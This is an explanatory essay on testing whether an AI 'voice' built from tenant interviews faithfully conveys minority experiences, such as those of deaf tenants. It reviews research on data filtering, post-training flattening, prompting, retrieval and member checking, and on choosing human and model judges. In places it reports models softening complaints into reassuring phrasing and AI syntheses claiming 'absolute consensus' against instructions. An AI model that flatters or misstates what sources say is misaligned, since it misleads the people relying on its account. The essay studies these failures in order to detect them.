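The deaf tenants spoke through an interpreter, so every word on their recordings is in the interpreter's voice. Cleaning software that keeps only the tenant's speech would leave four almost empty transcripts, and a later step that deletes very short files would remove them. Nobody would have decided to leave out the deaf tenants, but anyone who counted each group's interviews before and after these steps would see the numbers go from 28, 8 and 4 to 28, 8 and 0.

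Filters do remove some groups' words more than others'. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 of the huge text collections that developers use to train models. In one collection, it made up only 0.007 percent of documents. Another, C4, comes with and without a filter that drops pages containing words on a block list. The filter removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those a classifier had labelled as African American Language. Most of the 16 quality filters that Deas and colleagues tested were also more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language. Chu and colleagues' rule of keeping the posts most predictable to a language model could have a similar effect on a community archive.

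Counting documents isn't enough, though, because some of them may not be testimony. When native speakers read samples of what the classifier had found in C4, they often saw no features of the language. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and some posts came from companies' social media accounts. An archive can likewise hold a hundred documents about deaf tenants, all written by housing officers.

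If the voice uses retrieval, the search can also leave out an experience. A search for passages about what the move was like might rank "I saw the vans before I saw a letter" below dozens of passages about grief. The evaluator should therefore record which passages the search returns in each test conversation and how many come from each group.

### Asking directly

The direct question shouldn't give away the answer, as "Were the deaf tenants left uninformed?" does. The evaluator should also ask about something no tenant mentioned, such as how people got their pets back. If the voice invents a story about pets, its correct answer about the deaf tenants is weaker evidence that it knows what happened to them.

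Asking twice helps, once with the voice set up as staff will use it and once with the four interviews pasted into the prompt. If only the second attempt works, the account exists but isn't reaching the model. If both fail, the problem is in the model.

The language of the question can matter too. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared questions in English and in local languages across 13 places and roughly 80 models. Asking in the local language generally gave better access to local knowledge, but the models' weaker command of that language often hid the benefit. If some tenants gave their interviews in Polish, a model's failure to describe their experience in English doesn't prove that it lacks that knowledge.

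A model that leaves out an experience may be unable to recognise it, or may recognise it but still not express it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested for these two failures separately. They trained models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each option expressed one side. At intervals they ran two tests with nearly identical prompts, one telling the model to answer from the opposite side and the other asking which answer expressed that side.

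The two abilities declined together. When the model didn't follow the instruction, it usually couldn't pick out the matching answer either, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. An evaluator can run a similar test of recognition by showing the model two short accounts and asking which one a deaf tenant gave. If the model chooses wrongly, telling it more firmly to include the deaf tenants is unlikely to help.

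### When the model can say it but doesn't

A model that correctly answers a direct question about an experience may still not mention it unprompted. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Knowing Is Not Telling* for nine ethnic communities whose members live on both sides of China's southwestern border, such as the Hani in China, who are called Akha in Thailand. They looked for what they call identity ossification, in which a model describes such a community as if it belonged to a single country.

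The researchers wrote 11 open questions for each community, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people", and paired each with a yes-or-no question about a documented connection across the border. They asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both kinds of question, in English and Chinese, in separate conversations. A model judge then scored each open answer from 4 to 12 for how fully it presented the community as spanning borders. One qualified member of each community also scored a sample of answers, and their scores agreed well with the judge's (0.75, where 1 is perfect).

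The models answered 316 of the 396 yes-or-no questions correctly. If missing knowledge were the problem, their open answers should have scored higher when they got the corresponding fact right. Those answers averaged 8.50 when the model got the fact right and 8.35 when it got it wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. In one case, a model confirmed that Hani and Akha communities share a culture, then denied any connection across the border when asked an open question about that culture. Three more models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also showed no relationship between getting the facts right and scoring well on the open answers.

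The rate of ossification depended on the model and the language. Sun and colleagues found it in 10 percent of GPT-5.1's English answers and 63 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese ones. Chinese is the language of the state that classifies these communities, though not the mother tongue of most of them, and it has an official category for each one. A landlord's vocabulary might have a similar effect on answers about tenants. If a question uses "the decant", the trade's word for moving people out, the model could answer with the landlord's version of events.

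The study's yes-or-no questions concerned documented connections, so "yes" was presumably the right answer to most of them, and a model that tended to agree would have passed without knowing much. Sun and colleagues swapped the order of "yes" and "no" in the instructions, which rules out a preference for whichever came first but not a habit of agreeing. They also tested only the models' general knowledge, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison on a voice with its archive in the prompt.

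*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in personal advice. Human replies to 1,280 situations posted on Reddit were supportive 46 percent of the time, and the rest challenged the writer, gave practical help or did something less constructive. Replies from three leading models of late 2025 were supportive between 91 and 99.8 percent of the time. Yet in a smaller open model, the researchers could identify the approach a situation called for more accurately from the model's internal activity than from its replies. This matters for the tenants because a model that is usually reassuring may soften their accusation that "nobody told us anything" to "communication could have been better", even when it is given the interview.

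### Why models flatten groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, give two explanations based on how developers train models. First, web pages seldom state their author's identity, and when a page does say "blind people", the writer may well be sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person will therefore draw on what others say about blind people. Second, training rewards a model for producing likely text, which Wang and colleagues think discourages it from reproducing the range of things members of a group would say.

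One study compared answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 free-text answers per question from members, outsiders and each model, then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. When asked what it is like to live in America as a person with impaired vision, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). For non-binary people, they did so in 16 of 24. One model, asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, began its answer by saying that it could not see the border.

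The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. But the models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all run in the summer of 2023 and now very old. The experiment also examined only the models' answers. Wang and colleagues didn't compare a model trained on members' words with one trained on outsiders' words, so their explanation of the cause is plausible but not established by the experiment.

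Their second explanation is weaker, because the usual training objective doesn't favour the commonest answer. The objective, cross-entropy, charges a model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever the next text turned out to be. If the tenants' experiences split 70/20/10 and the model gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its average loss is

−(0.7 ln p₁ + 0.2 ln p₂ + 0.1 ln p₃).

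A model that matches the tenants' answers has an average loss of 0.80. One that outputs "neighbours" 98 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly has a higher average loss, 1.40. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point in general terms and reports that fine-tuning can correct models that are too uniform or too varied. Real models fall short of the optimum, so flattening can still happen, but minimizing the loss doesn't require it.

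Later training is a more likely cause of the loss. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to produce answers that people or other models rate highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Dierking and colleagues give the standard result that the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. Raters might slightly prefer an answer about neighbours to one about wiring or letters because it is touching.

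| Reward advantage times β | Neighbours | Relief | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 94.5% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

A mild preference among raters thus leaves the less preferred experience almost absent from what the voice says. Dierking and colleagues' own training runs support this. They trained copies of three models towards each side of six cultural values, and soon nearly all the answers expressed the trained side, even on topics the training hadn't covered. Because they changed only the training, this is the strongest causal evidence here. It is also an extreme case, since nobody would deliberately train a tenants' voice on grief alone.

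Evidence on ordinary training is less consistent. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compared ten open models, some trained on human or AI preferences and some not, on two tasks that involved associating colours with words and judging which of two things is more like a third. The preference-trained versions mostly showed the same or less variety among simulated individuals than the versions without that training, though one model family was an exception. No model matched the variety among people.

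Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one model, Olmo 3, through every stage of post-training. One version learned from worked reasoning written by two other models and lost 62 percent of its variety of meaning at the first stage. Another version, trained on examples from more sources, lost 38 percent at that stage and a further 23 points in preference training. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Where the variety is lost therefore depends on the training data, and an evaluator can't assume that preference training caused the loss.

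Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the problem to an earlier stage of training. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and taught it the format of a metaphor, with no examples about time. It repeatedly wrote "time is a river". They conclude that the preference was there from the start and that later training only revealed it. This fits with the other studies if later training strengthens what the model already favoured. But it means switching to a less heavily trained model might not restore the deaf tenants' experience.

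The claim that safety training distorts how minorities speak has less support. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) had ten small and mid-sized models rewrite 2,120 Reddit sentences from a dataset on hostility to autistic people. Each model wrote one version as an autistic person talking to other autistic people, and one as a non-autistic person talking to other non-autistic people. In the seven models with usable output, the autistic versions kept slightly fewer of the original words but about as much of the meaning. Some models' failures were more striking than these averages. Mistral NeMo often produced only the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version, but a normal paraphrase for the non-autistic one. Dolphin Mistral made up stereotyped content and still scored well on the automatic measures.

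Rizvi and colleagues conclude that distortion grows with the intensity of alignment, but they compared models with different training rather than one model before and after alignment. One of those models, Dolphin Mistral, is marketed as "uncensored". Their prompt also told the models to save the results to a spreadsheet, which may have caused some of the stray headings.

The comparison with autistic readers covers just 15 sentences and two people. One sentence was a question about whether "autism speak" used to be good. The readers recognised this as a reference to the organisation Autism Speaks and thought the question was sincere. Most models interpreted the phrase as the way autistic people talk and labelled the sentence hostile. The readers also caught a slur in a community joke that every model missed. An evaluator who uses a model to check whether an experience was preserved may therefore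 conclude the opposite of what is true.

| Suggested cause | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Filters remove some groups' words | Direct measurement: Deas and colleagues ran filters and compared what remained |
| Training text mixes members' words with outsiders' | Argument; the answers resemble outsiders', but nobody varied the text |
| Training for likely text flattens groups | Argument, and the mathematics of the objective counts against it |
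| One-sided later training | Controlled experiment |
| Ordinary later training | Comparison of versions or stages, which differ in data as well as method |
| Preferences from the earliest training | Experiment, mainly on metaphors |
| Safety training distorts autistic communication | Inference from differences between models |
| National framing of cross-border communities | Measured in answers; Sun and colleagues say they can't tell where it comes from |

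### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest fix, and it suits an experience that the model can describe but leaves out by default. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of prompting five open models to speak as people from 15 combinations of race and gender. The prompts varied in format ("You are…", "Think of…" or a short interview) and in how they indicated identity (a label, a form-like description or a surname). Interviews and surnames produced fewer stereotyped words in self-descriptions than "You are a Hispanic woman". On survey questions, the interview format brought the best model's answers somewhat closer to real people's, while surnames made little difference.

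The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was good at finding a group's majority opinion but matched the spread of opinions worse than random answers did. In 88 percent of cases it put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on one option.

Wang and colleagues also got answers closer to Black participants' own by using names instead of labels. Neither method helps the deaf tenants, because surnames don't signal deafness. Lutz and colleagues also found that models sometimes mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that naming the culture in the prompt brought out knowledge that otherwise stayed hidden, but made the answers more stereotyped.

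Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for a better prompt. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's did. Murthy and colleagues got more variety by adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt than by using personas, but that variety is noise and won't supply the missing experience.

When a voice has an archive, giving the model the testimony itself looks more promising than giving it any persona. Spangher and colleagues' models also gained more from a few relevant facts than from being told whom to speak for. Forty interviews may fit in one prompt. If they don't, the developer can reserve space for passages from each group so that passages about grief can't take up all of it. The developer can then instruct the model to include every experience in the interviews, with its number and its reason. None of these studies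 tested that instruction on testimony, so the evaluator has to check it with the same 100 conversations as before.

### Changing the training data

If the developer fine-tuned the model and it fails the direct question, the developer can add more of the missing accounts. Fortier and colleagues' results suggest that a few may not be enough, and that the experiences the model finds least likely need the most repetition. When they added one metaphor that the model already favoured, it appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the outputs. A single copy of an implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn it.

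Repeating accounts in the training data can make an experience seem more common than it is. If the developer includes each deaf tenant's interview seven times, the data contain 28 such accounts, as many as there are about lost neighbours, and the voice may present the two problems as equally common. After rebalancing the data, the developer should recheck the proportions as well as the coverage.

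Dierking and colleagues tried a more targeted repair on models that had lost the other side of a cultural value. They briefly trained these models on the recognition questions alone. The models' ability to answer from either side rose from near zero to over 90 percent, and they mostly kept their usual answers. Some of that gain may be carry-over, because the recognition questions closely resembled the instructions in the final test. The same training might let a tenants' voice answer a direct question about the deaf tenants, but the voice might still not mention them unprompted.

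Dierking and colleagues propose changing what comes up unprompted by giving the model a target mix of perspectives during training and penalising it for straying. They prove that in the ideal case this changes only how often each perspective appears, not the answers within it. That is reassuring for quality, but if every answer about the deaf tenants was softened before this training, the model would give softened answers more often afterwards. The practical version of their method has had only a preliminary test in two settings.

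Training on people's own words avoids the softening but can introduce other faults. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate human advice, its variety returned to human levels, but much of its challenging advice turned cynical. Experienced advice-givers ranked the imitations above the original model only about a quarter of the time. The researchers got better results when human replies guided the approach, the model wrote the words, and they then trained it for quality, though raters also saw more potential for harm in that model's advice. A model that speaks for tenants has a different job from one that gives advice. Raters may dislike an angry answer about the letters, but if the tenants were angry, making the answer pleasant would bring back the softening.

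### Steering by disagreement

In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) present DISCA, a method for correcting a model's answers without changing the model. DISCA uses World Values Survey data to build four personas for a country: young, middle-aged and older people, and the country as a whole. The model chooses between two options as each persona, and DISCA records how strongly it leans towards one. DISCA then moves the model's answer towards the panel's average and looks for a nearby point that no persona strongly objects to. It gives that adjustment less weight when two separate searches give different results. Finally, it pulls each answer towards a running average of its earlier answers for the same country.

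DISCA brought seven models closer to the recorded preferences of people in 20 countries on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The gap shrank by 10 to 24 percent for six of the models and by 3 percent for the smallest. Dao-Sy and colleagues switched off each part in turn and found that the panel and the running average accounted for most of the gain. Removing the search for a point nobody objects to, the part that might protect a minority, made almost no difference and slightly improved the average score.

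Dao-Sy and colleagues examined two models and found that in just over half of the dilemmas, at least one of the four personas came out worse by the method's own measure. They say the method "does not protect every persona" and suggest adding a rule about the worst-off one.

For a collective voice there is a deeper difficulty. The reasoning behind DISCA treats each persona as a noisy reading of one true national preference, so that disagreement is a sign of error. The best share of the panel's correction to apply is

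Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/N),

where Δ is the correction really needed, τ² is the variance among personas and N is their number. With Δ = 1, four personas and a variance of 4, the model should go only half way. That makes sense for a pollster estimating one figure. But the eight relieved tenants aren't inaccurate readings of the other tenants' grief, and the deaf tenants' complaint isn't on the same scale at all.

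DISCA also chooses among fixed options, while a tenants' voice has to tell people things. Averaging the personas' probabilities worked better than DISCA when the target was a spread of opinion over several options. When the prompt already stated the relevant social norm, the model did better with no steering, which is another reason to put the interviews in the prompt first. The panel might still be useful for deciding when to ask the tenants. Dao-Sy and colleagues recommend holding back an answer or passing the question to someone else when the personas strongly disagree, and the landlord's staff could then ask the tenants themselves.

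## Choosing who judges

After each repair, someone has to read the voice's new answers and decide whether they now faithfully represent the deaf tenants' experience. The evaluator could ask the tenants themselves, hire trained qualitative researchers or use another language model.

| Judge | Can see | Tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community members | Whether their own experience is in an answer, and mistakes that outsiders overlook | Experiences unlike their own | Their time, and sometimes distress |
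| Qualitative researchers | How the accounts fit together or conflict | Meanings that only insiders know | Weeks of skilled work |
| Language models | Every interview and every answer, quickly | Which details matter, and why something is absent | Little to run, but a lot to check |

### What insiders notice

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) asked people across India to judge stories that language models had written about their home regions. Nine people in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys read GPT-4 stories about subjects such as weddings and festivals, highlighted whatever seemed wrong and explained why. The researchers built their list of errors from these comments, which they sorted into seven kinds of misrepresentation: cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios, clichés, oversimplifications, factual errors, language errors and logical errors.

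Most outsiders would miss many of these errors. In one story, a wedding guest wore a mundavalya, a piece of jewellery that only the bride and groom wear. Another called the decorative art at a Kolkata wedding "rangoli", a term used all over India, when the local art is called alpana.

Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 annotators from 71 regions, all native speakers of the languages they worked in, and called them experts because of that knowledge. After an hour's training, each annotator read five stories set in the place they knew. Across 540 stories by six models, they marked 2,925 misrepresentations, or 5.4 per story. At least one appeared in 88 percent of stories. Stories set in small towns and villages had more errors than those set in big cities, so a panel of people from big cities might have overrated the models.

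The annotators also rated how relatable each story was. Stories with more errors got lower ratings, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.27), so a reader's overall impression can't replace a line-by-line check.

The 24 people behind the list of errors all came from one academic institution, and their average age was about 24. Only one annotator read each story, so nobody knows how often two insiders would agree. A more serious problem for judging a collective voice is that the annotators worked by highlighting text, so they couldn't mark what a story left out. None of the seven categories covers a missing experience. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story, but its stories also contained the fewest culturally specific details. An evaluator who borrows the method should add a box under each answer where annotators can write what it left out.

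### Taking the findings back to the tenants

Member checking means returning an interpretation to the people it describes and asking whether it is right. *Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) describes a five-step version for large groups, which the researchers tried after interviewing 63 people with melanoma, a skin cancer. They wrote a four-page summary of their findings, with quotations and space for comments. Specialist nurses checked who was well enough to receive it, which ruled out 13 people who had died, were too ill or had no confirmed address. The researchers posted the summary to the other 50 and asked whether it matched their experience. They recorded who replied and analysed the comments alongside the interviews. Twenty-eight people replied, and nearly all agreed with nearly everything.

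Agreement like this is common and hard to interpret. In *How young people perceive change to occur in family therapy* (2024), 3 of 15 participants replied, and all 3 said the results fitted. In *Facilitators and barriers to community-based livestock abortion reporting* (2026), researchers in Uganda invited people at group meetings to challenge the findings, and nobody did. The findings may have been right. But Birt and colleagues cite a concern that patients may defer to researchers as they do to doctors, and note that disagreeing with a researcher face to face is hard. A tenant may also be reluctant to criticise something her landlord paid for.

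Silence is even weaker evidence of agreement. For *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* (2026), researchers contacted all 17 participants and received no requests for changes, but explicitly did not assume that this meant the participants agreed.

Checking also burdens the people asked to do it. Nevedal, Kowalski and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, warn that it can make people revisit painful events, and that participants may struggle to judge findings that merge many accounts and leave out their context. They reject the idea that member checking is a gold standard every study needs. In the block of flats, the burden would fall hardest on the four deaf tenants, because every retest needs at least one of them. The landlord should pay them for their time, and the evaluator should not make them read a hundred near-identical answers.

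People may also change their minds. *'Because my brain isn't as active as it should be'*, a study of people with a progressive brain condition, notes that participants may misremember what they first said and later events may change how they see it. A tenant who was relieved to leave in the week of the flood may miss her neighbours by winter. If she now rejects "I was glad to leave", the evaluator should keep her old view and add the new one with its date, so that the voice can still say she was relieved at the time.

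Leaders may dominate group sessions. In *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues (2026) took findings about the pressures that lead people to break conservation rules back to 88 people around a national park in Vietnam. Older men and leaders often spoke more, while women and younger people tended to defer to them. Village heads had recruited the villagers, and the park had chosen which staff attended. All nine staff were men.

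The researchers responded by splitting villagers into separate groups of men and women, each with a facilitator of the same gender, and by using pictures to explain the findings. Participants then reordered the researchers' ranking of the pressures, so people do disagree with researchers when conditions allow it. Rakowski and colleagues still concluded that these steps had reduced the inequalities but not removed them. For the tenants' panel, the evaluator should choose the members rather than leave the choice to the landlord or the chair of a tenants' association, and should hear from each member privately before any group discussion.

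### "Does this sound like us?"

Brandser, Cordova and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive care for adults with Down syndrome in Connecticut*, asked seven caregivers to check a summary of what they had said in a focus group. Six said the themes matched their experience, but all seven said there was nothing they wanted to change or add. If the researchers had asked only about changes, they would have recorded unanimous approval.

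The same thing can happen with the tenants. Suppose the voice says, "We lost our neighbours."

| Tenants | "Does this sound like us?" | "Is my experience in this?" |
|---|---|---|
| 28 who lost their neighbours | Yes | Yes, at least in outline |
| 8 who were relieved | Probably, since they know that most people grieved | No |
| 4 who are deaf | Probably | No |
| Approval | Up to 40 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

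Tenants who are asked "Does this sound like us?" have to guess what is typical. This hides experiences the voice leaves out, and can also lead tenants to mark down a voice that includes them. A hearing tenant who answered the door to a member of staff might say that "nobody told us anything" doesn't sound like this block.

Birt and colleagues' covering letter had a similar weakness, because it said the summary covered what mattered to "most people interviewed". Someone with an unusual experience could agree with the summary without finding herself in it. Birt and colleagues warn that such a person may feel "isolated and unheard". *Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* suggests asking people the more personal question of whether they see themselves or their experiences in the findings.

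*Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors* describes a more thorough approach. Researchers visited 25 of their 33 participants at home, discussed the findings about each person and explained how that person seemed to differ from the others. All 25 recognised themselves in the findings, though disagreeing with a visitor would have been awkward. The evaluator could similarly show a relieved tenant the voice's answer beside a passage from her own interview and ask what the answer has lost.

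### Who should be on the panel

Members can answer "Is my experience in this?" only for themselves, so if nobody on the panel shares an experience, nobody can check it this way. Choosing the panel at random makes that likely. Researchers do sometimes choose at random, as in *Seeking support or avoiding it?*, where four randomly selected respondents checked the final results. If the evaluator draws five of the 40 tenants at random, the chance that none of them is deaf is

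(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57.

| Tenants drawn at random | Chance that none is deaf |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 21 | 4% |

The evaluator would need to choose more than half the block's tenants to be 95 percent sure of including at least one who is deaf. A panel of five has only a 27 percent chance of including someone from each of the three groups. Even when it includes a deaf tenant, the other four members can outvote her.

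It is better to reserve places for people to whom the loss meant different things. A panel of nine could have two deaf tenants, so that neither has to speak for all four, two tenants who were relieved and three who lost neighbours. The evaluator could draw the last two members at random from everyone else, in case the evaluator overlooked an experience in the interviews. Lodgers who are willing to take part should have places too, since they may know of things that no leaseholder mentioned.

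A panel like this overrepresents the smaller groups on purpose, so the evaluator shouldn't report its approval rate as the tenants'. In an archive of thousands, no panel could include every experience, so the evaluator would have to find judges for each experience in the specification, much as Bhagat and colleagues matched readers to places.

### What trained researchers add

A tenant knows her own account best, but a researcher who has read all 40 interviews can see that two tenants mean different things by "home", or that 36 of the tenants never discussed how they heard about the move. This kind of analysis takes time. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues, 2026), a study of diabetes care at 12 American health centres, one researcher spent 15 hours labelling passages on four topics in three interviews. At that rate, 40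 interviews would take 200 hours, not counting the time to read them through or write up the results.

Researchers also have their own ideas about what matters. Ronaghi and colleagues left out themes they thought would add little for the health centres. That was sensible in a report meant to pass on useful new ideas, but a researcher working for the landlord might drop the deaf tenants' complaint for the same reason.

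### Language models as synthesisers

Ronaghi and colleagues also tested how much of this work a model could do. GPT-4o sorted notes from the health centres into themes much as the researchers had, and using model output cut the time needed to write a summary by 30 percent for one researcher and 55 percent for another. But when another model, o1, wrote the summary, it included all the material it was given, whether or not that material added insight. This is partly an advantage for a collective voice, because a judge that keeps everything will include the deaf tenants, but it doesn't help the landlord distinguish a possible fire risk from a scratched table.

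The team then used GPT-4o on 167 interviews, with a search tool to pick out passages on each topic. They estimated that labelling the interviews by hand would have taken one person nearly two years. The model often treated one person's remark as true of a whole health centre, and it was biased towards positive accounts over problems. To counter the positive bias, the researchers asked about barriers and difficulties alongside every question. An evaluator should do the same, since a model with this bias might miss problems such as the wiring.

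*On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (Pizard, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) reports two small trials, carried out largely by two students, that compared models' syntheses of research papers with unpublished syntheses done by hand. The models wrote very good summaries of single papers and did fairly well at sorting papers into descriptive categories. On a more interpretive task, their choice of categories agreed with the manual analysis only slightly more than expected by chance. When the researchers told a model to imitate a consensus of several experts, it distorted the papers' arguments, which is a reason not to ask one model to imitate a panel of tenants. The researchers often found that output that seemed useful at first was not, and they concluded that checking a model's synthesis may take as much effort as doing the work by hand.

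Newer models quote much more reliably than they interpret. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three tools the 102 articles behind a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms. Codex and Claude Code copied every quotation in their article databases word for word, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101. All three tools recognised the 18 articles that discussed the plume in depth, but they also classed 40 to 79 percent of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. A model with this fault, used as a judge, might count a tenant who only mentioned her neighbours as grieving for them.

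All three tools wrote syntheses that overstated how far the articles agreed. One claimed "absolute consensus", although the instructions forbade claiming consensus without evidence. This fault is especially serious in a judge that has to notice when eight people disagree with 28. Two experts found the syntheses largely accurate but rated all of them lower for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues partly blame their own instructions, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward interpretation.

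None of these trials tested whether a rare experience survived. Other evidence gives little reason to let a model judge that alone. Model judges have matched people's ratings only moderately, and autistic readers reversed a label that most models had given. But a model can do much of the searching and sorting if someone checks the results.

### Dividing the work

| Step | Who does it | Who checks it |
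|---|---|---|
| Find passages on a topic and copy them out | Model | A program matches each quotation to the transcript; a researcher rereads some interviews for missed passages |
| Sort the voice's answers by theme, with a pile for unclear ones | Model | A researcher reads the unclear pile, every answer said to mention a rare experience, and a sample of the rest |
| Decide which accounts mean the same thing | Researcher | The tenants concerned |
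| Explain contradictions and notice silences | Researcher | A second researcher, then the panel |
| Say whether an experience is in an answer | Tenants who had that experience | A researcher compares their reasons with the interviews |
| Decide whether the voice passes | Evaluator, using the specification | Any tenant can challenge the decision |

A researcher should still read all 40 interviews in full. Ronaghi and colleagues saw a risk that researchers would lose familiarity with their data if a model did the reading, and decided in advance which steps people had to do themselves.

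### When the judges disagree

Suppose the voice says, "Communication during the move could have been better." Seven hearing panel members think this is fair, but the two deaf members don't. A majority vote would approve the answer, and a larger panel wouldn't help, because hearing tenants outnumber deaf ones nine to one. How to settle a disagreement should depend on what it is about.

| Disagreement about | How to settle it |
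|---|---|
| What someone said in an interview, or what the voice answered | Look it up |
| Whether a person's experience is in the answer | That person decides, for their own experience only |
| What several accounts mean together | Discuss it and try rewording the claim; if people still disagree, report each reading and whether the voice passes under it |
| Whether an omission is serious enough to fail the voice | Apply the pass mark in the specification |

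By this rule, the answer about communication fails to convey the deaf tenants' experience, even if the other seven members think it succeeds. If the two deaf members disagree, the evaluator should ask the one who objects what is missing, and treat the answer as incomplete until then. A model's opinion can prompt someone to reread an answer, but it should never break a tie.

Averaging scores would be no better than voting. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' test, one expert rated Claude's synthesis clearly the best, at 4.3 out of 5, and Codex's the worst. The other put Codex's first but saw little difference between any of them. An average would put Claude's well ahead and hide that one of the two experts disagreed. Nevedal and colleagues prefer discussion to agreement scores.

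The rule gives every tenant a veto, but a narrow one. A deaf tenant can fail an answer for leaving out what happened to her, but she can't remove the other tenants' relief from it or change the number of people reported to have felt it. If she raises something that wasn't in her interview, the evaluator should add it to the archive as new testimony and not mark the voice down for missing it. An objection counts towards failing the voice only if it concerns an experience named in the specification. The evaluator should add other objections to the list of findings that the voice never stated, and the panel can ask for a new version of the specification if one turns out to matter.

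## Deciding whether one voice should be used at all

Suppose the panel finds every tenant's experience in the voice's answers, and the evaluator can trace each claim to an interview. One of the deaf tenants still objects: "I told the interviewer what happened to me. I never asked a computer to say it for me." She is disputing the voice's standing, meaning its right to speak for her. More testing can't settle that, because a voice can be accurate without having that right.

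### The problem of speaking for others

The philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. In one of her examples, which closely resembles a collective voice, the white Canadian author Anne Cameron wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a 1988 feminist book fair in Montreal, a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were disempowering for Native authors, and she agreed. Their objection would hold even if Cameron had every detail right, since she was taking up room that Native authors could have used.

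Alcoff argues that who is speaking affects what listeners take the words to mean and whether they believe them. If a tenant says "nobody told us anything" at a meeting, the landlord has to reply, but if the landlord's own software produces the same sentence, staff can note it and move on. Even with good intentions, people who speak for those with less power may also strengthen the habit of not listening to them.

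But Alcoff rejects the conclusion that people should speak only for themselves. Some people can't speak safely, and others are ignored when they do, so a person with an audience who stays silent may be abandoning them. Staying silent is also a convenient way to avoid being accused of getting others wrong. If the landlord scraps the voice and does nothing else, the 40 interviews will go unused and the deaf tenants will be no better informed next time.

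Alcoff wants people who would speak for others to examine why they want to speak, how their own position shapes what they say, whom they are accountable to and what effect their words have. The landlord should ask whether it wants a voice to avoid a difficult meeting. The evaluator can measure one effect by counting staff visits and calls to tenants before and after the landlord starts using the voice. If they fall sharply, the voice may be taking the tenants' place, as Cameron's books took room from Native authors.

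### Who answers for the words

Deb Roy, who directs the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, argues that someone should be answerable for every piece of text in public life, even if AI wrote it. His concern, described in the October interview *Q&A* (Dizikes, 2026), is that governments ask the public to comment on proposed policies, and AI can now produce realistic comments with no person behind them. In the discussions that Roy's centre helps run, software finds themes in what people said, but participants can check and override its output at each key step.

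In an earlier essay, *Words Without Consequence* (2026), Roy worried that people were getting used to "words without ownership". Speakers normally risk punishment, legal penalties or damage to their reputation, but these risks deter only someone whose future can get worse. In a passage quoted by MIT News, Roy writes that with language models "there is no such locus". If the tenants' voice wrongly says "we all had plenty of notice", the deaf tenants, rather than the model, bear the consequences.

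A named person can fill part of this gap by agreeing to investigate complaints, correct the voice and switch it off if necessary. The tenants can stay anonymous, just as a newspaper can answer for a story based on an anonymous source. But being answerable for the voice doesn't give that person standing to speak for the tenants. Cameron put her name on her books, so readers knew whom to criticise, but the Native writers still wanted her to move over.

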